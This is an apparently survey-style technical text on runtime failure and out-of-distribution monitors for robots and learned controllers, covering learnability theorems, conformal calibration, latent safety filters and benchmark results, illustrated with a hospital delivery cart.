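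### When can a monitor learn what is unfamiliar?

Gold's setting has no probabilities, but *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies a statistical version of the question. An algorithm gets data only from the familiar distribution and must choose a classifier that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is learnable if, as the data grow, the algorithm's average error approaches the best that any of its classifiers could achieve. The same guaranteed rate must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions that might arise.

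If every pair is possible, the answer is no, because normal and unseen situations can produce the same readings. Suppose the monitor measures only speed, and the cart sometimes moves at the same speed on the ramp as in a corridor. Any threshold then misjudges some readings, and the best threshold depends on how common ramp readings are. Normal runs contain no information about that, so the algorithm has to choose the same threshold whether the ramp is common or rare.

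Fang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, detection is unlearnable for classifiers of limited capacity even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends this result to classifiers of any capacity, even if the algorithm may take as many samples as each case needs instead of meeting a single guaranteed rate. Between any two logged readings there are values that the log doesn't contain. Without some further assumption, each of them could be a normal reading that hasn't come up yet or a sign of something new.

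Fang and colleagues show that detection becomes learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite and the neural network is large enough. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that it is also learnable if unfamiliar inputs always lie more than a fixed distance τ from the familiar region. Their algorithm accepts anything within τ of a logged reading and flags everything else. If normal floors never tilt more than half a degree and every ramp tilts at least three, then τ = 2 degrees works for the tilt sensor. Once the log has readings from across the normal range, the monitor makes no mistakes about tilt.

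Smooth probability densities can replace the fixed gap, provided that familiar and unfamiliar inputs still don't overlap. With either assumption, a fixed number of samples is enough in every case only if the familiar region has a limited size. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that such a gap may explain why detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks, since many popular benchmarks pair datasets that are far apart. But the hospital can't determine τ from its log alone; somebody has to know how steep ramps are. No such gap exists for the worn brake, whose first readings may look exactly like normal ones. In a longer treatment, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) keep the impossibility theorems and again stress that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice.

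These theorems are about learning from samples. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) shows that a limit remains even if the monitor has a perfect model of the familiar distribution. A monitor reduces each input to a score, and many different distributions of inputs can produce the same distribution of scores. If the cart normally visits twelve wards equally often, each visit has a probability of 1/12. If a fault then sends it to ward 7 every time, each visit still scores 1/12, so a likelihood monitor can't distinguish the faulty cart from the healthy one. The paper proves that for every single-input test, there are unfamiliar distributions whose inputs the test flags exactly as often as it falsely flags familiar ones.

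The proof covers only tests that judge one input at a time. A monitor that judged twenty visits together would detect the fault immediately. The proof also doesn't rule out detectors that work for a particular kind of novelty, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers should state which kinds they mean. When familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, a perfect density is zero on every unfamiliar input and separates the two without error. That holds in any coordinates, so it doesn't conflict with Le Lan and Dinh's argument, which applies where the density is above zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the high likelihoods of house numbers to errors in the fitted models. Their explanation seems plausible for photographs, but it is of little use to the hospital, because a log of 200 runs won't yield a perfect density.

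### Conformal calibration

Normal runs don't determine where danger begins, so builders often settle for a limit on false alarms, which conformal calibration can provide. The hospital sets aside 19 normal runs that it didn't use to fit the monitor, records the highest score in each, and sets the alarm threshold at the highest of the 19. If these runs and the next normal run all come from the same process, and none influences another, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score. The new run therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold.

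For a limit of 10%, the hospital would use the second-highest score instead. In general, with n runs and a target rate δ, the threshold is the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, counting up from the lowest (the brackets mean rounding up). Because each run contributes its highest score, the limit applies to whole runs, not single steps.

The argument depends only on the order of the scores, so it works for any score, however crude, and whatever the shape of the distribution. Even if the monitor gave every run a random number, false alarms would stay at 5%, but it would catch only 5% of the dangerous runs. The proof doesn't involve dangerous runs, so it can't limit how many of them the monitor misses.

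The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the hospital might have drawn. If the runs it drew were unusually calm, the threshold is too low. There is about a 14% chance that the hospital drew a set that puts the true false-alarm rate above 10%. If the hospital polishes its floors differently next month, new runs no longer come from the same process and the 5% limit no longer holds.

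*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* gives a proof of this kind for its robot monitor. The paper states that the proof covers recognizing successes, not failures, because a proof about failures would require failure data. For each of two tasks on real robots, the researchers had only ten successful runs, and they aimed for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%. With ten runs, no finite threshold can guarantee a rate below 1 in 11, or about 9%. They also trained and calibrated the monitor on the same runs, which the proof strictly doesn't allow, though they report that it worked well.

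Across all five tasks, the two types of threshold that the proof covers raised false alarms on 13% and 16% of successful runs and missed 41% and 28% of failures. The false alarm rates don't contradict the proof, because the tests included altered conditions. A third type, which sets a separate limit for each time step, missed only 9% of failures, but it raised false alarms on 35% of successful runs and has no guarantee, because a long run has many chances to cross a limit.

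### How many of the alarms are real?

When danger is rare, most alarms are false. In the hospital's test on 1,010 runs, only nine of the 59 alarms were real. Suppose 2% of runs are dangerous, and the monitor still catches 90% of them and raises false alarms on 5% of safe runs. In 1,000 runs, it would raise 18 real alarms and 49 false ones, so about 27% would be real. If only 0.2% of runs were dangerous, about 3.5% of alarms would be real, and the staff would probably stop responding long before a real one came.

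If 2% of runs are dangerous, as originally assumed, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8%, with no loss of detection, for half of the alarms to be real. Conformal calibration can guarantee that rate only with at least 54 held-out runs, and the higher alarm threshold would probably make the monitor miss more dangerous runs. The hospital can't do this calculation from normal runs, because it can't use them to estimate how common dangerous runs are or what share of them the monitor catches. The calculation also doesn't cover behavior that somebody has deliberately made to resemble the record, because this kind of monitor wouldn't flag it as new.

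### What labels and access to the code add

Labeled examples of bad behavior remove Gold's obstacle. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) apply the framework to a detector that must decide whether everything a language model produces is correct. The detector sees correct statements from an unknown set K, which belongs to a collection of candidate sets, and can also examine the model's outputs. They prove that a detector given only correct examples can succeed for exactly the collections in which a learner could identify K, which excludes most collections. If the examples also include incorrect statements, labeled as such, a detector can succeed for every countable collection.

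The same reasoning should apply to a monitor for the cart, with safe runs in place of correct statements. But the positive result assumes that the detector eventually receives every possible statement with its label. The cart's monitor would need a labeled example of every kind of accident, and nobody could say in advance when the list was long enough. The theorem is a good argument for recording near misses, but it doesn't show how to foresee the first runaway on a ramp.

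Access to the system's code is more useful here, because it lets engineers find behavior that no trace contains. Model checking is a technique that examines all the executions a program allows, where testing only tries some of them. Jeppu, Melham and Kroening (2021), in *Active Learning of Abstract System Models from Traces using Model Checking [Extended]*, use it to look for gaps in an automaton learned from traces. Their method repeats four steps:

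1. Learn an automaton that accepts all the traces collected so far.
2. For each of its states, write down a condition: if the system is in a situation that leads into this state and takes one step, the result must match one of the transitions out of the state.
3. Have the model checker test every condition against the code.
4. Wherever a condition fails, the checker returns a pair of consecutive observations that breaks it. Attach the pair to an existing trace and add the result to the collection.

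In every logged run, for example, the cart's brake stays on at the lift until the doors open. The learned automaton therefore has only two transitions from the waiting state: the brake stays on, or it comes off with the doors open. But the code also releases the brake after a two-minute timeout, which no run has reached. Model checking the code would find this release without waiting for a slow lift.

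When every condition holds, the automaton accepts everything the system can do, as far as the recorded variables show. If the automaton rejected a possible run, there would be a first step that the system can take and the automaton can't. That step would break the condition for the state the automaton had reached, but every condition holds, so no such run exists. While some conditions fail, the share that hold gives a rough measure of how complete the automaton is.

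Some of the gaps aren't real, because the checker starts from any situation that fits the condition, including ones the system can never reach. Jeppu and colleagues run a second check to rule these out, and if it is inconclusive, they keep the behavior. The automaton may then accept behavior that can't happen, but it still includes all behavior that can. They applied the method to 28 example programs for control systems, starting from 50 traces with random inputs for each program. They assumed they already knew how deep the second check had to search.

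This guarantee is far stronger than any that traces alone can support, but it also requires more. It covers only the recorded variables and what is in the code. An automaton that omits tilt could therefore be complete and still not represent a ramp. A checker could test the cart's brake controller on every possible tilt reading, including readings that no run has produced, and might show that the controller releases the brake on a slope. It couldn't show that the building has a ramp, or how the loaded cart would roll, unless somebody had modeled those too.

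The completed automaton would also make a poor alarm. It accepts the timeout at the lift as possible behavior, so a monitor built on it would give no warning when the brake came off. The useful product is the list of behaviors the checker had to add, which engineers can review before the cart does any of them.

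## Can the alarm come before the boundary is crossed?

Most of the alarms described so far need a reading from the new situation, so on the ramp they come at step 12 or later. To warn before the cart leaves familiar ground, a monitor also needs a model of where the cart's actions lead.

Suppose the top of the ramp were at the end of a narrow passage, beside a linen cupboard. In 40 of the 200 logged runs, the cart drives down the passage to the cupboard, where the log stops and staff pull the cart back out by hand because it can't turn round. The cart's position, speed and load at the cupboard all appear in the log, but none of its possible next actions do, whether driving on to the ramp, reversing or waiting. A monitor that checks each step separately accepts every step down the passage. The cart's last chance to stay within what the log covers is several steps before the cupboard, at the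 junction where the passage begins.

### Lyapunov density models

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, built a score that looks ahead in this way. It gives a state and action the lowest density that the system will meet from then on, assuming it chooses the best later actions. If P(s, a) is the density of state s and action a in the recorded data, the score is

G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of max over t ≥ 0 of [−log P(s_t, a_t)].

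A high score means even the best continuation passes through something unfamiliar. Suppose that, at the junction, entering the passage has a probability of 0.01 in the log and continuing along the main corridor has 0.015. The hospital accepts any action with a probability above 0.005, so a plain density monitor allows both. But a fitted model gives every action at the cupboard a probability of at most 0.00001, whereas in the main corridor the cart can keep circulating using only actions with a probability of at least 0.008. The passage scores −log 0.00001 = 11.5 and the corridor −log 0.008 = 4.8. The limit is −log 0.005 = 5.3, so the cart may take only the corridor.

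The score can be learned by working backwards. It starts as the plain score E(s, a) = −log P(s, a), and each round replaces it with

G(s, a) ← max{E(s, a), min over a′ of γ G(s′, a′)},

where s′ is the state that follows and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 1, the first round passes the cupboard's 11.5 back to the last step of the passage. Each further round passes it back another step, until it reaches the junction. None of this requires the log to show a ramp. It only requires the log to show that the passage leads to a place with no familiar way on. By the same logic, the monitor would refuse ordinary linen deliveries, because nothing in the log shows that staff will pull the cart out.

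Checking the density of several planned steps doesn't solve the problem in general. For any fixed number of steps that a planner checks, Kang and colleagues construct data in which the dead end lies just beyond the last step. The planner enters the dead end even if its density estimates and its model of the system are perfect.

The score was tested on a simulated hopping robot, a lunar lander and the control of a patient's blood glucose. In each test, a planner used a model learned from fixed data, and the score limited which actions it could choose. The planner earned more reward with this limit than with a plain density limit, a limit on disagreement between models, or no limit. The results depended heavily on how strict the limit was. The hopping robot fell over when the limit was loose, reached its target at a middle setting, and stood still when the limit was strict.

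If the score is correct and the system has no randomness, then after any action within the limit, some sequence of later actions will keep the system above the chosen density forever. But a learned score has errors, and with a discount below 1, the guaranteed density falls with each future step. High density also doesn't guarantee safety, and density over continuous readings still depends on the coordinates, as Le Lan and Dinh showed.

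### Learning from safe demonstrations only

A year later, Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, adapted a tool from control theory called a control barrier function. This is a function B that is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. In its simplest form, the system must always have an action that satisfies

dB/dt ≥ −k B,

where k is a positive constant. With k = 0.5 per second, B may fall by at most 1 per second when it is 2, by at most 0.1 per second when it is 0.2, and not at all when it is 0. The system can approach the boundary but not cross it. A safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if necessary, can then choose the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed.

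Engineers normally need to know the unsafe states to build such a function, but Castañeda and colleagues had only safe demonstrations. They first trained a model of which actions the demonstrators tend to take. For each familiar state, they drew random actions and kept those that were unlikely under this model. They then used a learned dynamics model to predict the next state after each of these actions, and labeled those states "unsafe" because they were reached by doing something the demonstrators wouldn't do.

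In one simulation, a controller drove a robot straight at its goal across a room with an obstacle in the middle. The filter cut the share of time the robot spent in collision or outside the room from 46.7% to 0.28%. In the other, a controller drove a car straight ahead in a corridor with four right-angle turns, and the filter cut the share of time in collision from 81% to 1.56%. A filter based on the density of actions reached 2.48% and 8.78%, respectively, at its strictest setting, but changed the controller's actions much more. Limiting the disagreement between dynamics models barely helped at any of the three settings tried.

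These results are impressive for a method that uses only normal traces. However, the training encourages the barrier condition only at the sampled points, so Castañeda and colleagues state that the filter isn't guaranteed to keep the system in familiar states. The unsafe examples also come from a dynamics model fitted to the same demonstrations. For the cart, those demonstrations include no tilted floor, so the unsafe examples probably don't either.

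### Forecasting labeled failures

Other researchers give the filter examples of failure. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, start with a world model and train a classifier on its latent states. The classifier outputs a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the latent state z shows a failure, such as a fallen block. They then learn a value V from the safety Bellman equation,

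V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)},

where z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a. V is the lowest margin that the system will meet if it does its best from now on. The equation has the same structure as Kang and colleagues' recursion, with a safety margin in place of density and the minimum and maximum swapped because high values are now good.

Suppose the loaded cart is running away down the ramp but hasn't yet reached the porter. The margin is +1 now and would be −1 at the collision. If even full braking ends in a collision, V is already min(1, −1) = −1. When the policy proposes an action, the filter predicts the next latent state and allows the action if V there is above a small threshold. Otherwise it substitutes the fallback action, which leads to the highest V. The latent state has too many dimensions to compute V exactly, so the researchers approximate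 V and the fallback policy by trial and error inside the world model, without causing further real accidents.

In one simulated example, a robot arm lifting a block knocked against two others. V turned negative at step 14, when the two blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen over. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. In another test, a real arm picked up an open bag of sweets using a policy trained on bags sealed on the inside. The arm often spilled about 85% of the bag without the filter, but with it, every spill but one was below 5%.

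The hazards in these tests were known, as with ProbGuard's forecasts; the training data for the sweets included 150 spills. Nakamura and colleagues note that the filter can at best avoid failure in its own representation of the world. When they trained a world model for a simulated car on data without right turns, the filter rated states as unsafe if only a right turn could have avoided a collision. Missing data made this filter too cautious, but it can also make a filter too optimistic.

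### Why a predicted future can return to familiar ground

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows the optimistic error with a Dubins car, a simple model of a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The world model learned from images in which the car never entered one rectangular region. When given a sequence of actions leading into that region, it predicted that the car would vanish from the region and reappear somewhere safe.

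The model is trained to produce latent states like those in its training data, so it tends to produce one even when an action leads into an unfamiliar region. The next prediction starts from that familiar state and continues normally. Berger and colleagues found a similar drift in longer forecasts. A filter trained on these predicted futures learns to treat entering the region as harmless. It can also underestimate the risk of known failures if the path to them passes through poorly covered states.

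A detector that examines only the predicted state is unlikely to detect the error, because that state looks normal. The evidence is in the transition, the combination of the current state and the proposed action, because the model was not trained on that combination.

### Treating disagreement as a failure

Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, adds the uncertainty of each transition to the state and treats high uncertainty as a kind of failure. It has five steps:

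1. Train a DreamerV3 world model and a failure classifier on recorded runs.
2. Freeze the world model and train five or ten separate networks to predict the next latent state, each with a mean and a variance.
3. Measure how much these predictors disagree about a transition, and call the result u.
4. Set a threshold ε for u by conformal calibration.
5. Learn V and the fallback policy from the safety Bellman equation, with a margin that also turns negative when u exceeds ε.

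The disagreement in step 3 is the entropy of all the predictions mixed together minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction).

The subtraction removes the noise that every predictor expects. Suppose two predictors expect the cart to move at 1.0 and 1.4 m/s. If each gives a standard deviation of 0.1, u is about 0.68 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two predictors. If each gives 0.4, the predictions largely overlap and u is only 0.12. (Seo and colleagues use a form of entropy, Rényi entropy of order 2, that makes this quick to compute.)

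For step 4, they find the level that 95% of the transitions in each held-out normal run stay below, then set the threshold at or above that level for 95% of such runs. They also tried using each run's highest value, but noise in u raised the threshold so much that the monitor missed many unfamiliar transitions. The drawback of using the 95% level is that a normal run of 100 steps may contain five alarms and still satisfy the guarantee.

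The margin in step 5 is

ℓ̃(z, u) = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive constant. It is negative if the state is a known failure or if the transition into it was too uncertain. Because the Bellman equation passes negative values backwards, a familiar state also gets a negative value if every way on from it is uncertain. At the linen cupboard, the predictors should disagree about every action, so the filter could steer the cart away at the junction. But if the view past the cupboard resembles an ordinary corridor, they may all predict more corridor, and there would be no warning.

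At run time, the filter replaces the policy's action if u exceeds ε or the predicted value is too low. If the fallback action is also too uncertain, the robot halts and asks for help.

### How UNISafe compared with other detectors

The Dubins car is the most direct test of warning from normal traces alone. Seo and colleagues trained the system on 1,000 safe runs that never entered two strips at the edges of the map, then defined those strips as the failure region. Because they knew the car's true dynamics, they could calculate exactly which states made failure unavoidable and compare each filter's ratings with those results. They also let each filter steer the car from safe starting points. They calibrated the thresholds for all the methods in the table on the same held-out runs.

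| Signal | Balanced accuracy | Unsafe states rated safe | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement (UNISafe) | 0.94 | 5% | 96.7% |
| Spread of the predicted means | 0.93 | 3% | 93.8% |
| Density of state and action | 0.92 | 12% | 76.9% |
| Largest predicted noise | 0.83 | 12% | 79.0% |
| Density of state alone | 0.77 | 44% | 64.0% |

The detector that used only the density of the state did worst, as expected if predicted states drift back toward familiar ones. Adding the action raised balanced accuracy almost to the level of disagreement, but the car still crashed far more often. This detector rated 12% of unsafe states as safe, and one such mistake can cause a crash. Calibration also mattered, since raising UNISafe's threshold by 0.3 lowered its balanced accuracy to 0.71.

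So an alarm can come before the boundary of an unseen region, even with no examples of failure to learn from. But everything unfamiliar in this test was dangerous, so nothing harmless but unfamiliar could cause a false alarm. In a second test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle but could safely drive off the edge of the map, where the world model had no data. To stop the filter from treating this as a failure, the researchers used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there. A hospital would similarly need someone to say which unfamiliar places are harmless.

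The second test also shows that the uncertainty penalty helps when the training data contains few failures. The data combined 1,000 expert runs that avoided danger with a varying number of random runs, some of which hit the obstacle. With ten random runs, UNISafe's balanced accuracy was 0.93, compared with 0.79 for a latent safety filter without the penalty. With 500, both reached 0.97 because the data covered the failures well.

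In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each filter was tested from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Incomplete | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter, labeled failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
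| UNISafe with density of the latent state | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| UNISafe with spread of the predicted means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe with disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failures, but it replaced more than a third of the policy's actions and still failed one time in five. Using the spread of the means led to slightly fewer failures, mostly because it left the task unfinished. The filter trained only on successes failed 28% of the time, which is worse than UNISafe, but it learned from 1,500 runs instead of 3,000, so the missing labels may not explain the whole difference.

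The researchers also tested a real robot arm on Jenga, where it has to remove a block without toppling the tower. They trained the system on 720 runs, including 90 failures. They then replayed the actions from 50 runs that had ended in a collapse, with a filter checking each action. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter that lacked the uncertainty penalty. UNISafe replaced 19% of the actions, and the other filter replaced 8%. Since all 50 runs were failures, the replays don't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a good player. In a separate demonstration, UNISafe kept working when the target block changed color, and it halted the robot when the scene looked very different from the training data.

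### When the predictors agree and are wrong

Disagreement between predictors can't reveal an error they all share. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested this in September 2026 with a Dubins car. The world model was trained on 1,500 ordinary runs, and then a slippery zone was added that made the car move 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold from the moment the car entered the zone until it crashed. A map of the scores showed no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone. The predictors had all learned from runs at the old speed, so they all made the same wrong prediction.

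The cart's worn brake would cause the same problem. The current state and proposed action look the same whether the brake is new or worn, so the disagreement is also the same, however the brake then performs.

Cao and Bansal's own filter uses the error that the world model has just made. At each step it does the following:

1. It measures the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one inferred from the new observation.
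2. It uses recent distances to set a radius around the next predicted state, up to a fixed maximum.
3. It searches within this radius for the state with the lowest safety value, and bases its decision on that value.

Adaptive conformal inference sets the radius by adjusting α, a target for how often the error may exceed the radius, at each step. In the robot-arm tests, α starts at 0.2. When the error exceeds the radius, α falls by 0.04 and the radius tends to grow. Otherwise, α rises by 0.01. The two adjustments balance when the error exceeds the radius on one step in five.

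In the slippery zone, the error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle. The warning came in time to avoid a collision, but after the car had entered the zone. Cao and Bansal describe the method as reactive, and their proof bounds how often the error exceeds the radius, not how often the system fails.

They also compared the filters on a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they changed the time scale of the world model or delayed its observations, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it kept classifying the arm's state as unfamiliar. The adaptive filter completed the most tasks and had far fewer failures than a latent safety filter without adaptation.

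On a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, how well the filters worked depended on what had changed. When the replayed actions suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, both UNISafe and the adaptive filter prevented many failures, because the action was unfamiliar. When the observations arrived ten steps late, they still looked normal, and the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as the adaptive one. A cart might do best with both signals, using disagreement to warn of unfamiliar actions in advance and observed error to catch changes that no forecast included.

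### What caution costs

A filter that replaces every action would prevent most accidents, but the cart would never deliver anything. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, November 2026) measures how much unnecessary caution a filter needs because of its latent representation. The paper groups logged transitions with similar latent states and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard, here an action that leads to a collision.

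Suppose a log has 100 safe transitions and five hazards, and 40 of the safe transitions share cells with the hazards, an overlap of 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell would have to refuse those 40 safe transitions to refuse all five hazards. Real filters can treat transitions in the same cell differently, so the overlap isn't a strict limit for them, but it indicates how well the representation separates safe actions from hazards.

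Mootz and colleagues tested three safety filter designs on a simulated ball that had to reach a goal in a U-shaped maze. A block stood at a random place in the maze, visible only to the camera. The first design uses safety labels to train a classifier on top of a finished world model. The second also uses the labels to help train the world model, as in UNISafe. The third uses them to train a separate encoder, a network that turns the camera images into its own latent state for the filter. The researchers calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of hazards.

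| Where the labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model's training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. With the separate encoder, the filter cut these figures to 6% and 1% with no loss of goals. With the other two designs, the filter stopped the ball before it reached most of its goals. Filters calibrated to the same miss rate can therefore differ greatly in how many goals they prevent the ball from reaching, depending on the representation.

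The first filter missed about 2% of all hazards, as intended, but 15% of those caused by the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and a hazard in the other, this filter never distinguished between the two. The world model had received images of the block but had not preserved the block in its latent state.

These results come from one maze and one world model. The filters learned from labeled hazards, so the results don't measure what is lost by avoiding novelty. The best design may also be hard to apply to unseen hazards, because its encoder learns to preserve whatever distinguishes the labeled hazards from safe actions, and that may not include a ramp.

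## What has been shown on robots?

Most of the evidence comes from robot arms that learned by imitation. People demonstrate a task, often by steering the arm remotely, and a neural network, called a policy, learns to produce the actions they took in similar situations. Many of these policies plan several actions at once. In a common test called PushT, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target outline. For this task, the policy in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* plans 16 actions, carries out the first eight and then plans again from a new observation. A monitor that uses the plans therefore gets new information only once every eight actions.

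Planning also involves chance, so if some demonstrators went round an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the policy may plan either route from the same observation. A monitor can sample many plans for one observation and compare them, which gives it evidence about the policy that the camera images don't contain.

Researchers usually label a run a failure if the robot doesn't finish the task within a time limit. This is easy to judge, but it doesn't measure harm. An arm that leaves a folded towel in the wrong place has failed but done no harm. In PushT, a run counts as a failure even if the block covers 89% of its target at the end. A run may also count as a success even though the arm jammed a plug before freeing it. A monitor that predicts task failure well could therefore be poor at predicting unsafe acts.

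### Training on successful runs only

Xu and colleagues built the FAIL-Detect monitor for cases where nobody has recorded failures. It learns a score from successful demonstrations and uses further successful runs to set a threshold that varies during the task. They compared nine scores, six of which come from trained models, including the latent-norm score and random network distillation (RND). The other three measure how smooth the planned actions are, how much successive plans disagree, and how far an observation lies from clusters of past ones.

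The tests covered four simulated tasks, including putting a square nut on a peg and passing a hammer between two arms, and two tasks on a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. To create unfamiliar conditions, the researchers raised a simulated camera by 10 centimeters partway through the run, crumpled the towel and put a spatula beside it, or supplied a green cleaning towel when the demonstrations had only white and gray ones.

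The best score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages slightly overstate the accuracy to expect in practice, because nobody could know beforehand which score would do best in a given setting. The latent-norm score did best overall, ranking among the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons in simulation and 9 of 12 on the real robot.

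How soon the alarm came depended heavily on the threshold. The table shows this for the disagreement between successive plans in familiar conditions. Times are in steps from the start of the run.

| Task | Average time to finish | Alarm with a fixed threshold | Alarm with a varying threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on peg | 151 | 352 | 119 |
| Hammer transfer | 469 | 655 | 313 |
| Frame assembly | 480 | 662 | 295 |
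| Can in bin | 116 | 384 | 306 |

With a fixed threshold, the alarm came so long after the robot would normally have finished that timing the task would also have shown that something was wrong.

In examples from Xu and colleagues, the latent-norm score raised one alarm as the nut slipped out of the gripper and another as both arms dropped the hammer. On the real robot, it raised alarms when a fold went wrong. Such alarms come before the end of the run, but they coincide with the error, so they give no advance warning of it.

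Most of the scores raised too many false alarms when the real robot worked in unfamiliar conditions with thresholds set in familiar ones. In some cases they flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues note that the successful runs in unfamiliar conditions were often slow or jerky, and suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. They also tried setting the thresholds from successful runs in the unfamiliar conditions, but a robot has no such runs when it meets a situation for the first time.

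### Erratic failures and confident ones

Sentinel, the monitor that Agia describes, checks whether a policy keeps changing its plans. Successive chunks overlap, so the last eight actions of one PushT plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the next. Each time the policy plans again, Sentinel draws a batch of plans and measures the statistical distance D between the old and new batches over these shared moments. It adds the distances up over the run:

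η_t = Σ_i D(old plans_i, new plans_i).

The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a level that 95% of successful calibration runs stayed below. This relies on the hypothesis in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) that large distances go together with later failure.

A robot can also fail while its plans agree with each other, for instance by standing still or putting an object in the wrong place. To catch these failures, Sentinel sends video of the run and a description of the task to a vision-language model, which interprets the images and text to judge whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o, one of the models used, took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable for detecting a stalled robot but too slow to prevent a collision.

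In one simulated task, two mobile robots had to close a box. When Agia changed the box's size, the robots succeeded 41% of the time. The consistency check caught 99% of the failures and raised no alarm in 93% of the successes. In tests made up mainly of confident failures, it caught only 44%, but adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%. On a real robot pushing a chair under a table, the two together caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

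The alarms for the chair came 9.6 seconds into the run on average, but this doesn't show how long they came before the error. Agia states that the method detects failures as they occur and isn't meant to predict them.

The consistency check scored lower when other researchers tested it. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* reports a balanced accuracy of 71% on PushT, using runs from Agia's dataset, compared with over 90% in Agia's test. The later test added up distances over a window of recent steps instead of the whole run, which probably explains part of the gap. A total over the whole run keeps growing, so it can identify failed runs partly because they last longer.

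Plans can also change for good reasons. Suppose half of the cart's plans pass a bed on the left and half on the right. Once the cart commits to the left, all its new plans go left, so the distance from the old batch is large even though nothing is wrong.

### Requiring two signals

FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raises an alarm only if both its RND score and the uncertainty of the planned actions are high. To measure the uncertainty, it draws a batch of plans, divides space into cells and counts how many plans put the robot's hand in each cell at each future moment. If p_c is the share of plans in cell c, the entropy at one moment is

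−Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c,

and the score is the sum over all the moments in the chunk.

Entropy measures uncertainty better than variance does when a cart has two good routes to choose from. Suppose half of the cart's plans go through one cell and half through another two meters away. The standard deviation is one meter, but the entropy is only one bit. If the cart instead has no clear route, with its plans spread evenly over eight neighboring 10-centimeter cells, the standard deviation falls to about 0.23 meters while the entropy rises to three bits.

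FIPER sums each score over a window of recent steps because a policy can often cope with a brief oddity. The tests used three simulated and two real tasks, with changes to the block size, the target position, or the starting position of the rope or chair. The table gives the alarm time as a share of the maximum run length, averaged over the failures that FIPER caught.

| Task | Calibration runs, all successful | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Balanced accuracy | Time of alarm |
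|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 50 | 75% | 57% | 0.66 | 32% |
| Stacking blocks | 50 | 84% | 62% | 0.73 | 28% |
| PushT | 50 | 98% | 44% | 0.71 | 32% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 10 | 100% | 70% | 0.85 | 33% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 10 | 100% | 93% | 0.96 | 27% |
| Average | | 91% | 65% | 0.78 | 30% |

The results were best on the two real tasks, but each had only 20 test runs. The averages are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the window lengths and threshold type that gave the best results across all five tasks, which requires knowing which runs failed. They chose settings for the competing monitors the same way, and none averaged above 0.69 in balanced accuracy.

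An alarm at 30% of the allowed time leaves most of that time remaining, but the error may come long before the limit. The alarm also comes well after the robot first sees the altered object, which in most tests was in view from the first image. One exception was a rope that the researchers had twisted about its own axis. It looked normal until the robot put one end down and the rope sprang back.

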